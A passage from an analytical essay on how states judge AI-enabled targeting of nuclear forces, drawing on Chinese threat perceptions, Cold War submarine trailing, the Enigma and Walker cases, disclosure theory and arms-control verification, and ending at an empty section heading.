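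Zhao argues instead, in the article that Semafor summarises, that Chinese leaders believed apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine American confidence. If so, the arsenal's growth is little evidence of how easily Beijing thinks its missiles could be found. The silos fit Zhao's explanation somewhat better. A government that mainly feared that its missiles were becoming easier to find would have little reason to put hundreds of them where anyone can photograph them, unless it planned to launch them before they were hit or to make an attacker use up many warheads.

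### Can anyone call these fears overestimates?

Calling an estimate too high requires a true value to compare it with, and nobody has published one for American targeting. Much of the Chinese writing also makes claims about what AI "could" do, which are almost impossible to disprove. Suppose that in 2026 Beijing put a 10% probability on an American system that could find 90% of China's launchers, then learned in 2040 that no such system had ever existed. The estimate might still have been reasonable when Beijing made it.

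Some of the fears can still be compared with other evidence. Fear for the silos is well founded and does not depend on AI. A belief that the United States can already find nearly all of China's dispersed launchers would probably be an overestimate, given how many Iranian launchers survived a much longer search in conditions far better for the attacker. Concern about the mid-2030s is much harder to call an overestimate, because the threat by then depends on how quickly AI, sensors and missiles improve. Stanciuc's account includes no detection probabilities from the Chinese studies, so it doesn't show which of these beliefs their authors hold.

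### When belief is enough

Believing that AI can target nuclear forces can be dangerous whether or not the belief is correct. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argue that a tracking and targeting system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." They think AI might struggle to find every enemy launcher because the data are limited. They add that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that works, presumably because the state that owns it might be tempted to try it while the defending state would still have time to react.

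The study draws on three workshops in May and June 2017. At the second, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target its opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed, including a prominent specialist in generative adversarial networks, a method in which one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot recognise. This group thought that most machine-learning methods are inherently open to manipulation, so a defending state could fool them. The disagreement fits MacKenzie's finding about missile accuracy, that people closer to the technical work are more aware of its uncertainty. But the workshop had only 19 participants, and AI has changed greatly since 2017.

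Russia's behaviour supports the broader argument that a state may respond to the threat of a disarming strike without waiting for proof that its adversary can carry one out. In 2015 Russia revealed a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a huge nuclear warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret the drone as a response to Russian fears about American targeting and missile defences.

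The danger of overestimating an adversary's AI targeting depends on how the state responds. If China overestimates the threat, it might waste some money on better netting, or it might prepare to fire at the first sign of attack, which could start a war.

### Why erring on the high side can fail

Officials often defend a high estimate as the cautious choice. An example with made-up numbers shows when that is true. Suppose a state faces a 1% chance of nuclear war over the next ten years if its forces are well hidden. If they are vulnerable and it does nothing, the chance is four percentage points higher. Better hiding would remove three of those four points. Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any land, would also remove three, because an attacker could no longer expect to destroy the state's missiles on the ground. But it would add two points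 of its own, because the state might fire on a false alarm.

| What the state believes and does | Chance of war if its forces are vulnerable | Chance of war if they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Believes they are safe and changes nothing | 5% | 1% |
| Believes they are vulnerable and hides them better | 2% | 1% |
| Believes they are vulnerable and adopts launch on warning | 4% | 3% |

If a state would respond by hiding its nuclear forces better, it is sensible to risk overestimating the adversary's AI. Better hiding cuts the chance of war from 5% to 2% if the high estimate is right, and the state loses only money if it is wrong.

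Launch on warning is different because it triples the chance of war for a state whose forces are safe. Let *q* be the probability that the forces are vulnerable. The chance of war is 1 + 4*q* percent if the state does nothing and 3 + *q* percent under launch on warning, so launch on warning is safer only when *q* is above two-thirds. Suppose the evidence supports a *q* of 30%, but analysts report 80% to be cautious. Launch on warning would then raise the chance of war from 2.2% to 3.3%, but the reported figure would make it appear to cut the chance from 4.2% to 3.8%.

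The result depends heavily on the risk of false alarms. If false alarms added only half a percentage point of risk, launch on warning would reduce the danger whenever *q* was above about 17%, but if they added three points or more, it would never reduce the danger.

There are reasons to worry about this risk in China. According to the US Defense Department, cited by Zhang, China has begun building a launch-on-warning capability. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that the Chinese system probably does not require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They think Beijing would rather reduce false alarms with technology than with political safeguards that might slow its response. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, some Chinese experts hope AI will help separate real warnings from false ones,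 while others fear that an enemy could deceive it.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer who trusts an AI system too much might not question it. A government that overestimates its rival's AI may also overestimate its own, and would then rely on its own AI when deciding whether to fire.

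China cannot hide its silos better, so it can either plan to launch its silo-based missiles on warning or accept that an attack might destroy them. It can accept losing them if it expects enough of its mobile launchers and submarines to survive. If Beijing overestimates how well American AI can find those launchers and submarines, it could therefore adopt launch on warning for its silo-based missiles, even though AI has done little to make the silos easier to find.

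## Will AI targeting be underestimated?

The opposite prediction is that defending states will be too confident. A rival's targeting system may work well without leaving any trace, and analysts may conclude from this that it doesn't work. The failures of earlier systems also lower analysts' expectations. Software can improve suddenly, too, with no new hardware for a satellite to photograph.

The more likely a working system is to leave traces, the more their absence should reassure a state. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival can follow their submarines, and a year passes without any sign of it. If a working system had a 90% chance of leaving a trace in that year, their estimate should fall to about 2%. If the chance was only 10%, it should fall only to about 18%. Analysts who mistake the second situation for the first will be complacent. Team B made the opposite mistake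 when it treated missing evidence as ominous.

### How the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines

The United States had this kind of capability long before modern AI. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the Soviet submarines had to sail through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. A network of seabed microphones called SOSUS picked up their sound, using a layer of the ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS could not pinpoint a submarine, but it was accurate enough to direct an attack submarine to a place to wait. The attack submarine then followed its target, sometimes for the entire patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could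 often find the target again.

Soviet commanders had some evidence of this. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following. But Moscow could not tell from a few collisions how often the Americans were there. If Soviet crews noticed three followers in a year and assumed they had noticed half, they would have estimated six in total. If they had actually noticed only one in twenty, the total would have been 60.

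*Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), a blog post that appears to quote a popular history, claims that American submarines shadowed nearly every Yankee-class missile submarine that came within range of the United States. It also says that the American advantage depended on the Soviets never realising how often this happened. The post is a weak source, but its account fits Press's statement that the United States at times trailed every Soviet submarine.

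Many Western experts did not know either. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable that a fleet-wide covert trailing operation could be long maintained". Garwin was right to expect countermeasures, but they took years to arrive. In the 1950s, most analysts at the RAND Corporation had similarly assumed, wrongly, that the United States could not locate Soviet air bases. By then American intelligence was already mapping Soviet military sites, partly by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union.

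### What John Walker told Moscow

The spy John Walker gave the Soviet Union much better evidence. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, writes that Walker's ring let the Soviet Union decipher US Navy messages from 1967 to 1984, more than a million of them according to a senior KGB defector. Smith, a US Navy captain, thinks many messages were months old by the time the Soviets read them, which limited their use in operations. In Smith's view, the worst damage probably came from what the messages taught the Soviet Navy about its own inferiority.

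Soviet practice did change. In the 1970s the navy introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union, and protected them there with ships, aircraft and other submarines. These defended waters became known as bastions. Soviet submarines also became quieter. According to The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020), some naval circles supposedly called the much quieter Victor III attack submarines "Walker" submarines.

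It is hard to say how much of this Walker caused. Soviet engineers had started work on the Delta's long-range missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker sold anything, so Moscow already had reasons to keep its submarines near home. Knowing about the problem also did little to protect submarines already at sea. In March 1978, more than ten years after Walker began spying, USS *Batfish* intercepted a Yankee-class submarine in the Norwegian Sea and trailed it.

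The US Navy kept hunting Soviet missile submarines after they withdrew to the bastions. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, report that tracking them was the top priority of the Navy's operational intelligence in the 1980s. By then Moscow seems to have understood the danger. One interviewee in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* believes the Soviets knew exactly what the Navy planned to do, probably with Walker's help.

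The evidence for American success is stronger for the early 1970s than for the bastions, because much of the later record is still secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". But the early trailing alone shows that a state can go years without knowing how exposed its submarines are.

### Warnings that two navies explained away

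Unlike the Soviet Union, which lacked evidence about how often the US Navy followed its submarines, the German navy in the Second World War had plenty of evidence that its enemy was reading its messages, but explained it away. From the spring of 1941, British codebreakers supplied intelligence from messages that the German navy had enciphered with its Enigma machines, and the Royal Navy used it to steer convoys away from U-boats. German officers became suspicious several times, but they mostly blamed spies and made only a few checks and small changes. When the war ended, Admiral Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, still did not know that the British had been reading the messages.

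Smith gives several reasons for this. Aircraft patrols, radar and radio direction-finding could all explain how the Allies kept finding U-boats, and the British encouraged such explanations by acting on deciphered messages only when they had a plausible cover story. Replacing the cipher across all the German armed forces mid-war would also have been very difficult. And the naval intelligence service that investigated Dönitz's concerns was also responsible for the ciphers.

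A series of inquiries can reach the wrong conclusion even if each one is reasonable. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 1% chance that the enemy is reading the cipher, and a suspicious event is twice as likely if the enemy is. One event raises the chance to about 2%. Ten independent events should raise it to about 91%, but investigators who start again from 1% each time will report about 2% after every event.

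The US Navy made similar mistakes about Walker. Soviet intelligence ships kept appearing in the right places to watch American exercises, and Soviet submarines were improving faster than American analysts had forecast. From the early 1970s, Richard Haver, one of the Navy's most experienced analysts of the Soviet fleet, periodically saw signs that something was wrong, but investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. The FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985, and USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) suggests that the spying might have continued if not for his ex-wife. A month after the arrest, the head of the Navy still said the problem was under control. The KGB defector revealed the scale of the losses the following month.

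However, navies do sometimes notice that their messages are being read. Germany was also reading British naval messages early in the war, and the British worked this out and introduced a better cipher. A state can also protect itself by accident. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats, although it had not concluded that the old system was broken. The change largely stopped the British from reading the U-boats' messages for about ten months.

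### Why the Scud hunt may mislead

Past failures to find mobile missiles can make a state too confident that its own are safe, if the next search takes place under different conditions. Long and Green quote the China analyst James Mulvenon, who cited America's "continuing failures with 'Scud-hunting'" as a reason to think that China's mobile missiles might soon be safe from a first strike. They object that the United States had done almost nothing before the 1991 war to map where the Scuds were based or hid. Iraqi crews also communicated by landline or courier, which left American radio receivers little to intercept.

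A nuclear launcher is harder to run that way because its crew must be able to receive an order quickly, and headquarters will probably want regular reports on where the weapon is. Over years of peacetime exercises, a searcher could match intercepted reports to particular roads and launch sites.

The United States began preparing for such a search in 1985, when a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the standard was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet force. By 1988 an Air Force analysis had found a way to retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. Censors removed two pages about the agency's own work on mobile missiles from the history, so outsiders cannot tell whether the standard was met.

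Chinese or Russian planners could make the same mistake when they draw lessons from the Iranian launchers that survived in 2026, if they forget that the United States might have prepared much longer to search Chinese or Russian territory. But low expectations are often justified, and are not always what Horowitz calls a trust gap. For example, a planner who doubted American space-based radar tracking in 2004 would have been right for at least the next 20 years.

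### Could AI speed up sensing research?

Two recent papers argue that AI could make past experience a much worse guide. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The US Navy plans to use its Columbia-class missile submarines until late in this century. On these assumptions, before the last of the twelve submarines had gone on its first patrol, sensing would be about 50 years beyond the level the Navy could have expected at the end of their lives.

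They also ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where an adversary would see almost nothing. They suggest that uncertainty about AI may have produced "a period of false stability", in which governments put off expensive changes because nobody can show they are necessary. This would differ from complacency, because officials could estimate the danger correctly and still do nothing.

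*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives a historical reason to take a sudden advance seriously. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions of the most complex protein structures in a regular competition rose from about 14% to 32%. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has already achieved to arrive in the 2070s, about half a century too late.

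They warn against taking comfort from the lack of public disclosures, because a state would hide a discovery that gave it a military advantage. They also say no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover, so a country has to run the experiment itself. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

Jason Pruet helped write both papers, so they are not independent warnings. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the OpenAI paper admits that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Each institution also has an interest in the conclusion. OpenAI sells AI. The 2025 paper's other two authors work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the paper proposes a large new AI facility for the American nuclear laboratories.

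Protein prediction is also an unusually favourable example, because researchers had a large public collection of solved structures to learn from and could check each answer against an experiment. Generous and colleagues list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. That seems right for a program that sorts existing recordings, especially since a navy can use recordings of its own submarines. It is much less true of a method that relies on an unfamiliar physical effect, which researchers would have to measure at sea.

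The need for new hardware would slow progress further. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use outside a laboratory. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive would have only ten times the range. Even if that raised the range from 1 kilometre to 10, searching the open ocean would still take the 80,000 or more sensors of the earlier example. A rival would have a good chance of noticing the factories and ships needed for that many sensors.

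A barrier across a strait would be much cheaper. The passage between Taiwan and the Philippines is about 250 kilometres wide, so a line of 13 such detectors could cover it, and a navy could lay them in a few nights. China's submarines have to pass through straits to reach the open Pacific, so a sudden advance in sensors is more likely to surprise China than the United States.

Sudden improvement is most plausible where the searching state already has the data. A better program could search years of stored satellite images and sonar recordings without anyone laying a new cable or launching a new satellite. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told the OpenAI researchers that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations", and searching for such patterns does not depend on a new sensor.

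### Official confidence and the limits of physics

The US Navy remains publicly confident in its submarines. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Wolfe (2026) called them the "most survivable leg" of American nuclear forces and said that their Trident missiles carry over two-thirds of the country's deployed warheads. Submarines could have become easier to find and still be the most survivable leg, as long as silos and bombers were more vulnerable. But Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, argued that sensors everywhere and large-scale data analysis might together make even mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable.

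Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives better reasons for confidence than Wolfe does. He expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because noisy data limits how much information algorithms can extract. A sonar program may make millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, even one false alarm per million decisions would give the operators 24 false alarms a day.

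Quieter submarines can also offset gains from better processing. If a new submarine emits a quarter as much sound power as the old one, a simple detector has to listen about 16 times as long to find it at the same distance. By then the submarine may have moved and the background noise may have changed. AI can do better than a simple detector by recognising patterns in the sound, but it cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. Stefanick adds that the same sensors help a defending navy find the submarines hunting its own, and that the sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home.

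This is a strong argument that software alone won't find a quiet submarine in the middle of an ocean, but it doesn't cover the other ways a navy can lose its secrecy. The US Navy found Soviet submarines by using good microphones, watching ports, waiting in narrow seas and reportedly tapping undersea cables. The Royal Navy found many U-boats by reading their orders. Physics puts no comparable limit on what an adversary can learn from intercepted messages, supply deliveries and patrol habits, and AI is well suited to combining these sources.

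### Would a rival trust a system it had never tested?

Sceptics also argue that no leader would rely on an untested system. That objection applies to the strike itself, but a state can practise finding and following an adversary's actual forces in peacetime, as American crews did for years with Soviet submarines.

They could also count many of the submarines they missed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and account for each one, in port or at sea. If a navy knows its rival has six missile submarines, sees two in port and is following the other four, it knows it has found them all. It would be much harder for a state hunting 100 launchers among a million lorries to know this.

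Jeremiah also stopped short of claiming that the Navy could carry out a disarming strike. He felt comfortable that it could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. A state that counts on its rival doubting that a strike would fully succeed may still underestimate the danger of losing most of its force.

### Who is likely to be complacent?

Defending states have strong reasons to look for weaknesses, and some do. The US Navy has its SSBN Security Program, and Chinese researchers have published more than 100 studies on American military AI. China therefore seems unlikely to be complacent overall, although it could still overlook a particular method. The risk is probably higher for the United States, because its missile submarines have been safe for decades and its officials have grown used to saying so.

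A military can also miss a weakness that it has good reason to look for. The German navy had strong reason to find out whether its cipher was safe, but it gave the investigation to people who would have had to admit their own failure if it wasn't.

### How to tell justified confidence from complacency

A state can measure how likely it is to notice a threat. Suppose its own attack submarines secretly follow its missile submarines on some patrols, and the missile submarines' crews notice 20% of the time. If those crews then notice no foreign submarine on 60 ordinary patrols, the state can be 95% confident only that rivals followed fewer than about 24% of them. If the crews had noticed the state's own submarines 90% of the time, the limit would be about 5%. Both limits are too low if the rival's submarines are quieter than the state's own.

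It can also try to provoke a reaction. The German navy could have sent an Enigma message ordering U-boats to meet at an empty patch of ocean, then watched for Allied aircraft. A missile force could have a decoy launcher send a radio message from an unusual place and see whether the rival uses drones or satellites to take a closer look. A reaction would be strong evidence that the rival is listening, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it isn't, since a careful rival may hold back to protect its source, as the British did.

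How an assessment is done is further evidence of how far to trust it. Confidence is easier to justify if the assessors keep a running record of unexplained events, say in advance what would change their minds, and do not run the force they are judging. For AI, they also need to date their conclusions and repeat the tests when much better models appear. A navy that last searched its own sonar recordings with 2024 software has little basis for confidence about what a rival could find in similar recordings today.

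## When states reveal, hide or limit what their systems can do

A state searching for its rival's nuclear forces can influence the rival's estimate by revealing, hiding, exaggerating or offering to limit what its targeting system can do.

Unlike most weapons, a clandestine military capability works only while the opponent does not know enough to counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of alleged American methods for disabling North Korean missiles before launch through cyber and electronic attack. North Korea could fix the weaknesses these methods exploit if it knew what they were. The paper's title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine that would destroy the world in retaliation deters no one because Moscow has not yet announced it.

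### Green and Long's theory

Revealing a capability can deter a rival or reassure allies, but it also invites countermeasures. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could duplicate that capability and doubts that the rival could counter it.

Two cases from the 1980s show why a state might hide one capability and reveal another. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept quiet about it because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington published intercepted Soviet radio calls to prove that Moscow was lying. It had other ways to listen, and Soviet air defence was unlikely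 to overhaul its communications quickly.

Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s American leaders hid their success because they feared that the Soviet Union would build quieter submarines. The Soviet Union did so after John Walker's spying revealed that success, but slowly. Owen Cote of MIT dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. In January 1986 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, wrote openly that American forces would attack Soviet missile submarines in a conventional war.

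Green and Long conclude that the submarine case confirms their theory, but the greater openness of the 1980s has another possible explanation. Walker had already told Moscow a great deal, so Washington had less left to protect. American officials had also never fully hidden their intentions. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (1986), Perse reviewed official statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they had implied attacks on Soviet ballistic missile submarines throughout. Those statements revealed what the US Navy wanted to do, but not how many submarines it was following.

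David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the theory in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). As the title suggests, revealing a capability also risks spreading it, because a rival that learns a method works may copy it as well as counter it. This matters a great deal for the United States, which keeps most of its deployed warheads on submarines. If it demonstrated a new way to find Chinese submarines, China might learn how to find American ones.

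Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, and that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody practises with it. This is less of a problem for AI targeting, since a state can practise in peacetime by secretly searching for its rival's real forces.

### Applying the theory to AI targeting

The more detailed a disclosure is, the more it helps the defending state hide its forces. If the United States announced that it could find 60% of China's mobile launchers, China would learn that it had a problem but not how to fix it. China would learn much more from a list of ten launchers and their positions. Suppose half of its launchers use old netting, and all ten on the list are among them. The chance of that happening by coincidence is about 1 in 1,000, so China would know to replace the old netting.

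The other question is whether the searching state could replace what it lost. The answer differs between parts of the same system:

| What the state might reveal | Could it replace the capability? | Could the rival counter it? | What the theory suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of silos | Yes, from many satellites | No, silos cannot move | Reveal |
| A stolen movement schedule | Not easily | Yes, within days | Hide |
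| Software that recognises launchers under netting | Often, by retraining it | Yes, with new netting | Unclear |
| A new sensor that detects submarine wakes | Not easily | Perhaps, after years of redesign | Unclear |

When a rival learns about a capability, the owner should expect to lose a share *r* × *u* of its value, where *r* is the chance that the rival counters it and *u* is the chance that the owner then cannot replace it. If *r* is 80% and *u* is 20%, as might be true of recognition software, the expected loss is 16%. For a stolen schedule with both at 90%, it is 81%.

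States should be more willing to reveal their software than their spies or unusual sensors, because they can retrain software after a defender adapts. A defender that hears a lot about its rival's AI should therefore not assume that AI is the main danger. Retraining only works, however, if the defender's countermeasure leaves some signal to detect. Retrained software may find a launcher under new netting, but not one that has moved into a tunnel.

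The political gain is also doubtful when the targets are nuclear weapons. A rival that learns its launchers are exposed might back down in a dispute, or it might prepare to launch on warning. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu model when states reveal secret capabilities during crises. States might do so as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. But a crisis would be a dangerous time for a defending state to learn that its launchers are exposed, because it could change its launch orders in hours but would need much longer to dig tunnels.

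### Exaggeration and demonstration

A state can get some of the benefits of a targeting system by pretending to have one. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck. American ships were better but looked less impressive because they stored their missiles inside the hull. Software can't be displayed this way, so a state that wants to impress a rival with it has to make claims or give demonstrations.

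Some governments may even want a rival to respond. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, suggests revealing some secret capabilities to make a rival spend money on countermeasures. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American investment in bombers exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence in this way. Doing this with nuclear targeting is risky, because China might spend the money on tunnels, which would make its forces safer, or on more missiles and a launch-on-warning system.

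Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country that leads in AI to avoid overselling the technology's military potential when its rival feels insecure. But he notes that the US government has little influence over this compared with companies seeking investment. A defending state should therefore check who is making a claim before treating it as a signal from Washington.

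Green and Long expect a rival to disbelieve a claim made without evidence. If a state would say its system works whether or not it does, the claim should not change the rival's estimate. A demonstration that is hard to fake is better evidence. For example, suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the system works. If a working system would pass the demonstration 90% of the time and a bluffer would pass only 5% of the time, a success should raise the rival's estimate to about 89%.

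The defending state can judge a demonstration of the searching state's ability to find launchers unusually well because it knows where its launchers were. If the searching state told it where ten launchers had been at noon the previous day, the defending state could check those positions against its own records within minutes. Ten correct positions would show that the searcher had found at least ten launchers, perhaps on a day when it did unusually well. To learn the detection probability, the defending state would have to pick the launchers itself, for example by asking where numbers 7, 23 and 61 had been.

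That test would be convincing, but few searching states would agree to it, because the defending state would get clues from the correct answers about how its launchers were found and learn from the wrong ones which hiding places worked.

A state can sometimes avoid this problem through deception. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Similarly, a state that had found launchers by intercepting radio calls could reveal their positions and claim that its satellites had found them. The defending state might then buy better camouflage netting and keep using the same radios.

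### Promising not to target nuclear forces

A state searching for a rival's nuclear forces may instead want to reassure the rival, particularly if it fears that the rival will adopt launch on warning. It would have to show either that it cannot find those forces or that it will not try.

The United States tried the second approach from 1980 to 1982, when official statements on arms control denied that the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines. Perse thought Moscow probably found the denials implausible, given everything else American officials had said, though he inferred Soviet views from American statements rather than Soviet documents. The Navy had also said that its forces could not tell missile submarines from attack submarines, so any promise to spare the missile submarines would have been hard to keep. A promise about AI would face the same problem, because software that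 finds launchers for conventional missiles may also find nuclear ones.

Secrecy within a government further weakens denials. Green and Long describe American programmes so tightly restricted that many officials cannot know about them, even in classified war games. A diplomat might sincerely deny a capability that a small office in the Pentagon already has.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

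Inspection is an alternative to a promise, but states often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the fact that an agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Their model shows why weak monitoring is not enough. A state that cheats in a given period succeeds in building the forbidden weapon with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side notices the attempt with probability *τ*. Because a finished weapon is immediately visible in the model, cheating is discovered with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving aside the discount for future payoffs, a state will comply if this probability times its loss from being caught is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating.

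Suppose *λ* is 10% and the expected gain from cheating is 4 units. If satellites alone give a *τ* of 5%, cheating is discovered 14.5% of the time, and the state will comply only if its loss from being caught is at least about 28 units. If inspectors raise *τ* to 60%, a loss of about 6 units is enough. But the inspectors may also learn where the state is vulnerable, which could make an attack more tempting.

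AI targeting makes this worse because a finished detector can stay hidden, unlike a finished battleship. In the example, cheating would then be discovered only 5% of the time, so the state would have to lose 80 units if caught.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical settings:

- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.
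- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements limited large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

The Iraqi case is a warning for a defending state. If the United States refused to let Chinese inspectors examine Maven, that would be weak evidence that Maven can find Chinese nuclear launchers. It would have good reason to refuse even if Maven could not find them, because Maven also supports its conventional forces. Inspectors who tested Maven on photographs of Chinese launchers would also learn which kinds of camouflage defeat it.

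In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and both are widespread. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, for example, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Worsening relations may also have contributed. Only five of the technologies in the study fall into the dead zone, but the explanation fits a satellite image-recognition program very well.

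### Why nobody can prove that software is gone

Even unlimited inspection of known sites could not prove that a state had no targeting software. Suppose a state has 100 possible hiding places and inspectors visit ten at random. If it has hidden missiles at 50 of them, the inspectors have less than a 0.1% chance of finding none, but it needs to hide only one copy of a detector, which they would miss 90% of the time.

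The state could also really delete the program and build another later, perhaps within weeks. If inspectors correctly reported in March that the software did not exist, the defending state would learn little about whether it would exist in June.

### Limits on satellites and patrols

An agreement could restrict the parts of a targeting system that are hard to hide. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi argue that arms control, defined broadly as military cooperation between potential adversaries, could help manage non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

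A limit on radar satellites could keep the gaps between passes long enough for launchers to move without being imaged. The defending state could check such a limit by tracking objects in orbit. A rival could break it only by building and launching more satellites, which would give some warning.

The main obstacle to an agreement is that the same satellites also support conventional forces, and companies own many of them. To protect the launchers much, an agreement would have to cover commercial satellites, which would restrict a large civilian industry. It would still not cover drones or the interception of radio calls.

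Keeping attack submarines out of agreed areas looks more practical. The searching state would not have to reveal its software, and the defending state could listen for intruders in its own waters. If the defending state had a 20% chance of noticing each intrusion, independent of the others, it would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. But it might notice none if the intruders were too quiet for its equipment, and the searching state would have to give up an advantage it might want in a war.

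### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a technical way around the trade-off. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check what the chip was running and sign a statement about it, for example that the chip had not trained a model above an agreed size. Another country could verify the statement without seeing the model or its data.

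This could work for claims about large, declared data centres, but it is much less suited to proving that a state has no software for finding nuclear forces. Aarne and Petrie consider a promise not to develop technology that undermines nuclear deterrence "extremely challenging" to verify. They say it would be hard for a chip to detect even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. A chip would have similar trouble distinguishing a program that recognises large vehicles for traffic surveys from one that does so to find missile launchers.

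The scheme also works best against large violations. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. If they had tampered with only sixteen, the number of chips that the Chinese military laboratory requested, the chance would be 1.6%. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain available. Such amounts may be enough for a targeting model.

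### Talks between American and Chinese experts

In September 2026 two experts from a long-running US–China dialogue published proposals that depend less on inspection. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack those systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

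These measures address accidents and who makes decisions, not how well AI finds weapons. A commander could personally approve every launcher on an AI-generated target list without breaking any of the proposed rules. The hotline might still help if a malfunctioning program entered a nuclear command network and the other side mistook it for the start of a disarming strike.

A hotline would be useful only if the other side answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks Chinese officers would wait for instructions from top leaders, which could take days. A delay that long would be far too slow for a government deciding whether to launch before incoming missiles land.

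Vaynman and Volpe see managing behaviour as more promising than limiting AI capabilities, but note that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. The victim of a cyber intrusion may have time to respond, but the victim of a disarming strike would have much less opportunity.

### Would faster AI development bring clarity?

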